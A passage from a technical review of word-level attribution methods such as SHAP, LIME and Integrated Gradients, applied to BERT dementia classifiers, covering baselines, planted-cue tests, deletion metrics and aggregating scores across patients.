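| LRP | 1, with a backward pass | depends on the network | depends on the network |

Small datasets contain many cues of the first kind. Suppose six patients mention both the curtains and the window, and nobody mentions only one of them. The two words are then equally predictive in the training data, and the model may learn to respond to either. In a dataset of thousands, some people would say "curtains" without "window", and fine-tuning could separate the effects of the two words.

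An analyst who leaves out one word at a time would see a score of zero for both words and might rule them out as spurious cues. Shapley values give both words nonzero scores but split the cue's effect between them. If five words carried the same cue, each would score only 0.06, and the analyst could easily overlook them among the harmless words.

Scoring such words as a group solves this problem. The analyst finds suspect words that mostly the same people use, removes them together, and records how much the output changes, which in this example is the full 0.3. This takes one extra run per group and transcript. Comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out scores also helps. Two words with Shapley values of 0.15 and leave-one-out scores of zero are probably substitutes for each other, while leave-one-out scores of 0.30 would suggest that the effect requires both words.

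However, we should be cautious about interpreting the model's output when a text contains only one of the words. No training transcript contains "curtains" without "window", so the model's output for such a text is an extrapolation from its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that remove parts of the input.

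### Which output to explain

A label's logit is the score the classifier gives it before converting scores into probabilities. The dementia logit minus the other label's logit equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of dementia.

Probabilities are easier for clinicians to read, but they compress differences near 0 and 1. If removing a word lowers the log-odds by 1, the probability might fall from 0.50 to 0.27 in one transcript but only from 0.99 to 0.97 in another, so the word would score 0.23 in the first and 0.02 in the second. A model fine-tuned on a hundred transcripts may well assign most of them probabilities near 0 or 1, so log-odds are usually better for comparing words across patients. Probabilities are more useful for showing whether a word could change a diagnosis.

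The scores also depend on which label they refer to. Many programs compute scores for the predicted label by default. If "um" pushes the model towards predicting dementia, it gets a positive score when the model predicts dementia and a negative score when it predicts no dementia. These scores can cancel out when averaged across transcripts. Computing scores for the dementia label in every transcript avoids this.

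### What stands in for a missing word

Every method that compares a word's presence with its absence needs a way to represent absence. Deleting the word is simple, but it makes the text shorter and often ungrammatical. Replacing it with BERT's mask token keeps the length, but BERT learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so it may partly recover the missing word from its neighbours. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every token's vector is zero. No real text has this form, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

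The baseline should also have a neutral output. Zhou and colleagues studied a model that judges whether medical studies are rigorous. Their baseline was a sequence of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. The model gave this empty input an 11.7 percent probability of being rigorous, although 41.5 percent of the studies in their sample were rigorous. They warn that this low probability may have inflated the scores of words that suggest rigour.

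A dementia classifier may give an empty text a high dementia score. If patients in the training set said less than controls, the model may have learned that short transcripts indicate dementia. Ordinary words could then get negative scores simply because they make the text longer. The analyst can check for this by looking at the model's output for the empty text and repeating the analysis with words masked instead of deleted.

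None of these baselines is correct for every purpose, because each one compares the text with something different. Sarpong and Commey argue that this is a problem only if researchers omit their baseline from the report or present the scores as if they didn't depend on it.

### Word pieces, long texts and random samples

Clinicians need a score for the whole word even when BERT has split it into several tokens. Methods that remove words should remove all of a word's pieces together. For Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LRP, it makes sense to add up the pieces' scores, because this preserves the total. Averaging them would stop a word from ranking high just because it has many pieces, but the scores would no longer add up to the output. Gradient length needs particular care because its scores are never negative, so their sum always grows with the number of pieces.

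BERT reads at most 512 tokens at once. A picture description usually fits, but a clinical interview does not. If the program cuts off the rest, those words cannot affect the prediction, and the analyst should report them as unread instead of scoring them as zero. Alternatively, the program can divide the interview into sections and average the model's outputs. A word's contribution to the patient's result is then its score within its section divided by the number of sections. If the sections overlap to give the model more context at the boundaries, the analyst should add a word's contributions from all sections that contain it.

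LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run can rank the words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues, who report running times for 5,000 samples, describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations have several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A simple safeguard is to explain a few transcripts several times and increase the number of samples until the top words stop changing.

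*Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) set targets for LIME explanations of social media posts: across resamplings, an overlap of at least 0.60 among the top words and a rank correlation of at least 0.50. These targets are modest, since they still allow two in five of the top words to change. Integrated Gradients and LRP use no random sampling, so they give the same scores each time for the same model and settings.

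### Scores for a generative model

Developers can also fine-tune a generative model, such as Llama, to read a transcript and write a label. The output to explain is then the logit of a label word at the point where the answer begins. This works best when the label words start with different tokens, such as "yes" and "no", and the explanation targets the difference between their logits. Arras and colleagues did this for two verb forms. The difference depends only on how the model scores one label relative to the other, whereas the probability of "yes" can also fall because a third word became more likely.

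The instructions in the prompt will also receive scores. Methods that remove words should remove them only from the transcript, because otherwise they measure how well the model performs with incomplete instructions.

If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the label depends on that reasoning as well as the transcript. A cue can remain in the reasoning after the analyst removes it from the transcript. For instance, the reasoning may already mention that the speaker hesitates often. The analyst therefore needs to generate new reasoning for every altered transcript, which takes more computation and adds randomness.

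Gradient methods and LRP require access to the model's internal calculations, so they don't work for a model available only through a company's interface. Methods that remove words still work if the interface provides the probabilities of the label words. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because Integrated Gradients requires a great deal of computation for the largest models.

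### Asking a language model to rate the words

An alternative to these calculations is to ask a language model which words mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested a careful version of this idea in a study published in June 2026. They had fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a relative of BERT for biomedical text, on 42,575 articles to classify study rigour. They selected 200 articles spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample contained many difficult cases.

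They then compared SHAP's partition explainer and Integrated Gradients with word scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o could mask any tokens and get the resulting change in the classifier's output. It first masked every token individually, then masked 10 to 30 combinations of tokens in each of ten rounds, and finally gave every token a score. One version gave GPT-4o only the positions of the tokens, and the other also gave it the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

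To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the highest-scored tokens step by step and measured how far the probability moved in the direction that the scores implied. The table shows the average change:

| Explainer | All tokens | Tokens scored as favouring rigour | Tokens scored as counting against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
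| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o's ratings were a poor guide to which tokens the classifier used. Masking tokens that GPT-4o had rated as evidence against rigour lowered the predicted probability of rigour on average, when it should have raised it. Reversing the signs of all the ratings made the overall results worse, so GPT-4o had not simply swapped positive and negative. Its ratings were also almost uncorrelated with those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

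The ratings were not consistently plausible either. With access to the tokens, GPT-4o picked out "trial" and "randomized", which would look convincing in a report. But both versions rated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the human criteria and the other two methods.

GPT-4o failed even though it had the information it needed. The first round of masking had already given it the effect of removing each token, and a few lines of ordinary code could have turned those results into leave-one-out scores. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per article. The version in the study dates from November 2024. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could write code to calculate the scores, though the scores would then come from one of the standard methods.

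The study covers one classifier of published articles, which had far more training data than a clinical dataset provides, so the numbers may not carry over to patients' transcripts. It still gives a useful warning about the two standard methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which did equally well on the masking test even though the correlation between their scores was only 0.37. Part of this disagreement may come from the different ways they represent a missing word. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same units and baseline, and have little sampling error before treating a disagreement as real.

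## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do equally well on a masking test and still give different scores to the same word. To find out which method to trust, we need a model whose important words we already know. Researchers create one by planting a cue, which means adding an artificial word to the training texts of one class. If the model learns to rely on that word, a faithful method should give it the highest score.

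Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the highest-scored words to check whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. They need no retraining, but their results are harder to interpret.

### How a planted-cue test works

The best-known version comes from Google researchers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Their test had five main steps:

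1. Sample some of the texts, insert made-up words into the copies, and let those words determine each copy's label. The copies made the dataset 20 percent larger.
2. Fine-tune one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. Check that the first model relies on the made-up words. On new texts where only these words determined the label, every BERT model trained on an enlarged dataset was at least 99.7 percent accurate, while those trained on the original data were right half the time.
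4. Compute attribution scores for these new texts.
5. Count how often the made-up words get the highest scores.

The third step matters because a low score for a planted word is a mistake only if the model uses the word.

The researchers planted three types of cue: a single word that determined the label, a word that did so only if a certain other word was also present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If only one of the two words is present, the review keeps its original label.

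The main measure is precision, averaged over all texts:

precision = (planted words among the k highest-scored words) / k

Here k is the number of words in the cue. If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" fifth, its precision for that text is 0.5. The short reviews have about 20 tokens, so random scores would give a precision of about 0.1 for a two-word cue.

These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Single word, short reviews | Ordered pair, short reviews | Ordered pair, long reviews |
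|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Gradient length, the simplest method, almost always found the planted words. In the short reviews, where a single planted word alone determined the label, gradient times input ranked that word first only 29 percent of the time, so an analyst using it would usually have missed the cue.

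The settings also made a large difference. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 on the ordered pair with mask tokens as the baseline, but only 0.31 with the zero vectors that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and 0.14 with padding tokens. LIME's precision on the ordered pair in long reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000.

These rankings may not hold for other models. With an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, gradient times input found the single word every time, while gradient length found only about half of the words in the ordered pairs. In Arras and colleagues' verb test, gradient length worked well on BERT but not on a small Llama 3 model. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so their figures don't show how much results vary between training runs.

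The planted cues were also much stronger than most real ones, because they predicted the label perfectly and appeared in about a sixth of the training texts. An "um" that a transcriber recorded for 14 patients and three controls would be harder to find. Even so, the design has remained in use, and Sarpong and Commey value it because it establishes what the model relies on, which cannot be learned from people's opinions about which words are important.

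### Rarer cues and a different standard

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted more realistic cues. It inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative model. Although the names appeared in only about 72 of 24,862 training reviews, the model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original actor's. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review that mentioned the wrong actor.

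The researchers tested the explanations by comparing the scores for the planted name with those for random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients, as in the earlier results for BERT. They did not test gradient length, so we don't know whether it would also succeed here. The cue was rare, which is encouraging, but the 72 reviews containing it would make up two thirds of the ADReSS training set. We can't infer from this study that a model would learn a cue from two or three patients.

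Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) reached a different ranking in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each, changing only words such as "she" and "her". They then trained BERT on 3,864 of these sentences to tell the versions apart. A good explanation should highlight the changed words, since nothing else distinguishes the versions.

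Their measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that goes to the changed words. Integrated Gradients was the best explanation method overall for BERT, and LIME and a version of SHAP also did well. The plain gradient was among the methods that did worse.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Precision depends only on the top of the ranking, while mass accuracy also falls when other words get small scores. For example, in a 20-word sentence, the planted word might score 0.24 and each of the others 0.04. The planted word ranks first, so precision is 1, but it has only 24 percent of the total score. Gradient length is at a disadvantage on mass accuracy because its scores are never negative and rarely zero. Precision is the more relevant measure for an analyst who reads only the top of a list.

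None of the explanation methods matched a simple calculation of how strongly each word is associated with the label. But this calculation ignores the model, like the word list in the first step of the check, so it cannot replace the explanations. Wilming and colleagues deliberately judge explanations by associations in the data. If BERT had learned to guess the gender from a character's name, a method that highlighted the name would be faithful to the model but would lose points on their test.

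### Methods that favour certain words or positions

A method may give some words high scores regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on texts with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, ten times each and recorded which token got the highest score in each test text. Without bias, each position should get the highest score about equally often.

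The scores were often not spread evenly across the text. The researchers measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 for LIME and Integrated Gradients. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave much higher scores to the start of the text in one dataset. Some methods also gave certain tokens higher scores than others, such as full stops over commas.

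This matters for clinical transcripts because some words tend to appear in particular positions. Many speakers begin a picture description with "okay", so a method that gives higher scores to words near the start of a text could make "okay" look like a spurious cue. The plain gradient is closely related to gradient length, the most successful method in Bastings and colleagues' test. The plain gradient may therefore work well when the model has learned a strong cue but mislead when the model has learned very little.

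Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about causes, and the models did so almost perfectly. The plain gradient was no longer the most biased method, and which method was most biased depended on the model. BERT's highest-scored token was slightly more likely to be in the last of three sentences. A dementia classifier with 80 percent accuracy falls between these two cases, and the researchers call for work on models that have only partly learned their task.

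### Cues that the analyst does not expect

In a planted-cue test, the researcher knows which word to look for. Finding an unknown cue is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. The team planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

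They tested whether a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every cue and class.

The methods usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and explained images that contained it. When the images did not contain the tag, the explanations gave no clear sign of the problem. The methods were also unreliable for blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew about them. False alarms were common, with the methods often highlighting the tag for normal models that did not use it.

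The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about spurious cues gave the defective model a median rating of 3 when they saw explanations and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts, such as "stripes", rejected it. Those who saw heat maps, the image equivalent of word scores, still gave it a 3.

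*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It does not overturn the result about users, since an explanation can contain information that people fail to notice.

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to text. Some of the difficulty should be smaller with text, because a word is a distinct unit that an analyst can read and count. A suspicious "um" is therefore more like a hospital tag in an image than a blurred background. The list of words that separate the groups also reveals many cues that the analyst didn't know about. The analyst can then follow the researchers' advice to explain inputs that contain the suspected cue and compute the scores for the class that the cue points to.

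Other problems with image explanations probably carry over to transcripts. No single word represents transcript length or word order, so word scores may miss them, much as image explanations can miss blur. A method that highlights image tags the model doesn't use may also highlight words it doesn't use, so a high score for a suspect word doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

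A planted cue tests a method on an artificial problem, while deletion and insertion tests check its scores for the real model and transcripts. The analyst ranks the words of a transcript by how strongly they support the predicted label. The deletion test removes the words one at a time, from the highest score down. The insertion test starts with an empty text and restores them in the same order.

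Let f be the probability of the originally predicted label. Let Dₖ be the text without the k highest-scored words, and Iₖ the text with only those words. With K steps, the usual summaries are

deletion area = (1/K) × Σ f(Dₖ)

insertion area = (1/K) × Σ f(Iₖ)

where k runs from 1 to K. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are good.

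For longer texts, changing several words per step is faster. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) changes 5 percent of the tokens in each of 20 steps. It also records, rather than the probability, how often the predicted label flips. This reverses the interpretation, so a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good.

Two related measures use a single step:

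comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(Dₖ)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(Iₖ)

Suppose a model gives a transcript a dementia probability of 0.90. Removing the three highest-scored words lowers it to 0.55, and this drop of 0.35 is the comprehensiveness. Keeping only those three words lowers it to 0.84, and this drop of 0.06 is the sufficiency. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both suggest that these words matter to the prediction.

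But removing any three words might lower the probability. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the highest-scored words with random sets of the same size. In one of its examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of the original effect. If these words do better than 46 of 50 random sets, their win rate is 92 percent.

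This result is weak evidence when it comes from a single text. Four of the 50 random sets did at least as well, so the p-value is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10. The comparison becomes more informative across many transcripts.

Basu and Chakraborty tested two scoring methods, attention weights and gradients, on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the highest-scored words did worse than random words in the deletion setting. Gradients caused most of these failures, often by giving the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Win rate was also essentially uncorrelated with plausibility, which is how well the scores matched the words people had marked as important.

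### Why cut-up text can mislead

Deleting words produces texts unlike those in the training data. If the prediction changes, the model may have lost important information, or it may be responding unpredictably to broken sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effect of removing words and that the model was trained on texts altered in the same way.

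BERT only partly meets this condition. Its pretraining included texts with some tokens masked, but its fine-tuning usually doesn't. Masking a few words is therefore less of a problem than the early steps of an insertion test, when almost the whole transcript is missing. Bastings and colleagues also found that LIME often worked better on BERT when they replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. They suspect this is because their fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token.

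Deleting words also shortens the transcript, which can itself change the predicted probability of dementia. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same size helps separate the effect of length from the effect of the particular words deleted.

Another option is to replace words with words from other texts, which keeps the length the same. Basu and Chakraborty found that this can change the result considerably. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one Llama model's attention weights had a win rate of 86 percent with deletion but 43 percent with replacement. In five of the 28 attention results, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether there was evidence of faithfulness. The replacement words may themselves favour one label, so the evidence is stronger if both methods agree.

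Fine-tuning the model on altered texts would make them more familiar, but the test would then apply to a different model. With only 108 transcripts, the extra training could also change which cues the model uses.

Deletion tests can still give wrong results when the altered text looks natural. If the model responds equally to "curtains" and "window", removing only the higher-scored word has no effect because the other remains, so a faithful score looks wrong. Deletion tests also favour methods that compute their scores by deleting words. When a model has learned nothing, removing words changes little, so the tests cannot identify a biased method. In Kamp and colleagues' experiment with random labels, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, and these measures did not reveal the strong position bias of the plain gradient.

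### A test on kidney-stone patients

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined LIME on 467 anonymised hospital discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones. They fine-tuned a version of ModernBERT to predict whether a patient had stayed longer than the median. The model read up to 1,024 tokens of each summary.

For 20 summaries, the researchers removed LIME's ten highest-scored tokens one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two removals and changed little after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. LIME had found a few tokens that mattered, but most of its top ten contributed little. Analysts should be careful about interpreting the lower-ranked tokens.

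The researchers then looked at all 200 of these tokens. Many of the most common ones were underscores, numbers, and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such tokens, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral" ranked highest. The researchers regard the uninformative tokens as a weakness of word-level explanations.

However, some of these tokens may be the spurious cues the analyst is looking for. The hospital database behind the study replaces names, dates and other identifying details with underscores. A longer stay may produce a longer summary with more dates, so the number of underscores could predict the label. A high score for an underscore might then be faithful to how the model makes its prediction. Filtering the list makes it more plausible but could hide the cue, so the analyst should test odd tokens before removing them.

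In their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about an imaginary patient with chest pain and had LIME produce 500 versions with words missing. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 versions (17.2 percent). It gave a probability of 0.778 to one version containing fragments such as "Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin". LIME bases its scores on predictions like these, so strange responses to broken text can distort the scores.

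The 17.2 percent figure needs some caution because all 500 texts come from one invented note, and chest pain is already unusual for a model trained on kidney-stone patients. High confidence is also not always a mistake, since a fragment may still contain the words the model relies on. Comparing the fragments' probabilities with the intact note's would help, but the study does not give the latter. The demonstration shows that the model can be confident about incoherent text, but not how much this changed LIME's scores for real patients.

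### A planted-cue test for a small dataset

No study appears to have measured how often word-level explanations find a planted cue at clinical sample sizes. The planted-cue studies used thousands of texts, and the kidney-stone study, which had few, did not plant a cue. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence, from models trained on as few as eight examples. In masking tests, sampled Shapley values were more faithful than attention weights or Integrated Gradients. With little data, fine-tuned models gave less plausible explanations than models that received the task as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. But the study did not test whether any method could find a spurious cue.

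Analysts therefore need to measure the detection rate on their own data. For the 108 ADReSS training transcripts, the test could work as follows:

1. **Choose a word.** It should be absent from the transcripts and a single token in the model's vocabulary. An existing word such as "lantern" is better than a made-up one, because a hundred transcripts may be too few to train a new token. Check that the original model does not respond to it.
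2. **Plant it.** Insert the word at a random position in the transcripts of some patients, leaving all diagnoses unchanged. Try different numbers, such as 8, 14, 27 and all 54 patients, to see how strong a cue must be. Insert a control word into equal numbers of patients' and controls' transcripts.
3. **Fine-tune a new model.** Use the same settings as for the real one.
4. **Check whether the model relies on the word.** Insert it into the transcripts of the 24 controls in the test set and record the average change in the log-odds of dementia. Do the same with 20 unrelated words. If the planted word raises the log-odds more than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.
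5. **Compute the scores.** Explain the test transcripts that contain the planted word, using the method and settings intended for the real analysis. Record how often the word ranks first and whether its score points towards dementia. Also record how often the control word ranks first, which gives a rate of false alarms.
6. **Repeat.** Use several words and training runs, for example five words with four runs each. Count a success when the planted word ranks first in most of the test transcripts. The unit is the model, because transcripts explained by the same model are not independent.

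The planted cue should resemble the spurious cues the analyst suspects. If the main concern is an interviewer's question, the analyst should plant a short phrase. If it is a filler word, the analyst should insert a word several times per transcript. To test whether the analyst can find an unknown cue, a colleague can plant a word in some copies of the dataset but not others, without saying which copies or which word.

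Here are invented results for 20 models at each strength:

| Patients with the planted word (of 54) | Models that rely on it (of 20) | Relying models in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 27 | 18 | 16 |
| 54 | 20 | 20 |

These results suggest that the method would reliably find a cue that half of the patients share. Of 10 cues that each appeared in 14 transcripts, it found 6, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. The rate for real cues could be even lower, because they often appear in both groups and overlap with other words. If "um" appears in the transcripts of 14 patients and three controls, a low score would therefore not rule out that the model relies on it. A high score would be more informative, provided that the control words rarely ranked first.

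## Combining scores over patients and judging the words

If a scoring method finds planted cues reasonably often, the analyst can apply it to the real model and transcripts. For 48 picture descriptions, this produces several thousand scores, one for every use of every word. The analyst then has to summarize them in one line per word and judge which of the top-ranked words could be signs of the illness.

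### From single transcripts to one list

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde group the scores by word and compute two averages:

mean signed score = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ

mean absolute score = (1/N) × Σ |aᵢ|

Here N is the number of times the word occurs, and aᵢ is the score of its i-th use. The signed average shows whether the word tends to push predictions towards dementia or away from it. The absolute average shows how strongly the word moves predictions, regardless of direction. If "sink" scores +0.2 in ten transcripts and −0.2 in ten others, its signed average is zero but its absolute average is 0.2. Noise also raises the absolute average, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The analyst should therefore compare a word's absolute average with those of harmless words.

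Both formulas count uses of a word instead of patients, so one talkative patient can determine the result. Suppose one patient says "um" 40 times with a score of +0.02 each time, and four others say it once each with a score of −0.05. The average over all 44 uses is +0.014. Averaging within each patient first, and then over the five patients, gives −0.036, which reverses the sign. The per-patient average is a better guide to patients in general.

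### Why rare words rise to the top

A word's average score varies more when the word occurs only a few times. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent scores has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.1, this is 0.1 for a word that occurs once and 0.02 for a word that occurs 25 times. Many words in a dataset occur only once, and the highest of their scores will be far from zero even if none of them matters.

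Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues ran into this problem with 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits in *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (2025). They fine-tuned a relative of BERT to predict how much care each applicant needed, then averaged the scores of words and short phrases. Most of the leading phrases occurred only once. When they set a minimum number of occurrences, phrases that barely met it filled the top of the list. A ranking that used total scores and favoured phrases specific to one area of life produced phrases that were much more common, such as "short-term memory patchy". But this weighting needs several prediction tasks, so it can't be used for a dementia classifier, which has only one.

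Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, penalise rare words instead:

adjusted score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of occurrences, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To rank equally with a word that occurs ten times, a word that occurs once needs about 60 times the importance when λ = 4 and about 28,000 times when λ = 10. Wang and colleagues consider their results fairly insensitive to λ, but only 56 percent of the top 50 words were the same in both settings.

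A rare word with a high score may also be one person's habit. If a patient says "lovely" nine times and nobody else says it, the word's average describes only that patient. Requiring a minimum number of patients per word, rather than a minimum number of occurrences, guards against this. It makes sense to rank the remaining words by their average score divided by its standard error over patients. For example, a word with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 over five patients has a ratio of 1.8. It ranks below a word with an average of only 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14 over 16 patients, which has a ratio of 2.9.

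In a small dataset, such a minimum excludes many of the suspect words. A word used by eight of the 108 people in the ADReSS training set should appear in only three or four of the 48 test transcripts, so a minimum of five patients would probably remove it. The analyst should so look up every suspect word separately and report how many patients its average score is based on. Scoring the training transcripts as well gives more uses of each word, but the model may have memorised details of those transcripts that don't affect its predictions for other people.

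### Three versions of a dementia classifier

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's study, from August 2026, applied these averages to BERT. They trained three versions on the same 105 conversations about health and 108 ADReSS transcripts, and tested them on the 48 ADReSS test transcripts:

- The ordinary classifier reads only the transcript and predicts through a new classification layer.
- The prompt-based model reads the transcript inside a template that ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token. BERT fills the gap as it did in pretraining. "Healthy" counts as no dementia, while "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count as dementia.
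- The prompted classifier reads the same template but predicts through a classification layer. It shows whether the wording of the template makes a difference by itself.

They trained each version with five seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The prompt-based model had an average accuracy of 0.83 and both classifiers had 0.81, a difference of one of the 48 test transcripts. Over all 240 predictions, the prompt-based model alone was right on 20, and it alone was wrong on 17.

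The researchers then used Integrated Gradients to explain the prompt-based model's probability of dementia. They kept words that occurred at least ten times and in at least five transcripts on average, which left 163 words. The table sorts the ten highest and ten lowest signed averages by type:

| Type of word | Towards dementia | Away from dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Picture vocabulary | reach (+0.25), out (+0.18), cookies (+0.11), quiet (+0.09), by (+0.06) | lid (−0.14), cabinets (−0.10), curtains (−0.10), laughing (−0.08), washing (−0.08), off (−0.07) |
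| Conversational words | something (+0.18), anything (+0.13), well (+0.07), nice (+0.07), no (+0.06) | okay (−0.52), guess (−0.11), uh (−0.08) |
| Transcription marks | | xx (−0.07) |

Sorting the words takes some judgement. "Out" and "off" are in the first row because people describing this scene may say that water is running out of the sink or that the boy is falling off his stool.

These averages are based on fewer uses than the published counts suggest. The study pools the five seeds, so each use of a word counts five times. "Reach" has 55 occurrences in the published list but only 11 in the transcripts, from eight speakers. Words had to appear in at least five transcripts, which guarantees at least 25 pooled occurrences, so the minimum of ten occurrences had no effect. Five of the 20 words ("something", "quiet", "nice", "by" and "cabinets") appear in exactly five transcripts. Şerbetci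 and colleagues found the same pattern.

Comparing a word's signed and absolute averages shows how consistently it pushed predictions in one direction. "Lid" has a signed average of −0.14 and an absolute average of 0.15, so it counted against dementia almost every time. For "cookies", the averages are +0.11 and 0.30, so almost a third of its total effect pointed away from dementia.

A word's total effect over the test set also depends on how many speakers use it. The speakers who said "okay" used it once each, and it had an effect of −0.52 on a transcript. Those who said "uh" used it about three times on average, with a combined effect of about −0.24 on a transcript. But 41 of the 48 speakers said "uh" and only 12 said "okay", so "uh" had the larger total effect.

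Only "xx" is clearly a transcription mark. It is probably part of "xxx", which transcribers using CHAT write for speech they can't make out. However, the researchers removed punctuation, control symbols and the fragment "ex" before they made the lists. "Ex" may come from "exc", a CHAT code for remarks to be left out of later analysis. The lists therefore can't show how much the model relied on the removed marks, which are among the most likely spurious cues in the data.

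### How far two methods agree

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also ran SHAP's partition explainer on one seed of the prompt-based model. SHAP again favoured picture vocabulary and conversational words, but it matched Integrated Gradients on the direction of only 11 of the 20 words. Tossing a coin for each word would produce at least 11 matches about 41 percent of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36.

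Under both methods, "reach" and "well" pushed predictions towards dementia and "guess" pushed them away. "Cookies" had a positive average under Integrated Gradients but the second most negative average under SHAP. "Okay", the strongest word under Integrated Gradients, was not among SHAP's 15 highest or 15 lowest words, although it occurs often enough to qualify. Its SHAP average must therefore be within 0.009 of zero, compared with SHAP's highest average of 0.045.

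SHAP also scored forms of the same word in opposite directions. "Dry" and "reach" counted towards dementia, while "drying" and "reaching" counted against it. It is hard to think of a symptom that would explain this. Differences between training runs may explain part of the disagreement between the methods, since the SHAP scores cover one seed and the Integrated Gradients scores cover five.

Methods may agree more when a text contains an obvious clue. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on five correctly classified medical abstracts. All five methods picked out "liver" in the abstract on digestive diseases, but agreement was weaker for broad categories that overlap in meaning. A picture description rarely contains such a clear clue to the diagnosis.

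### Weak and negative test results

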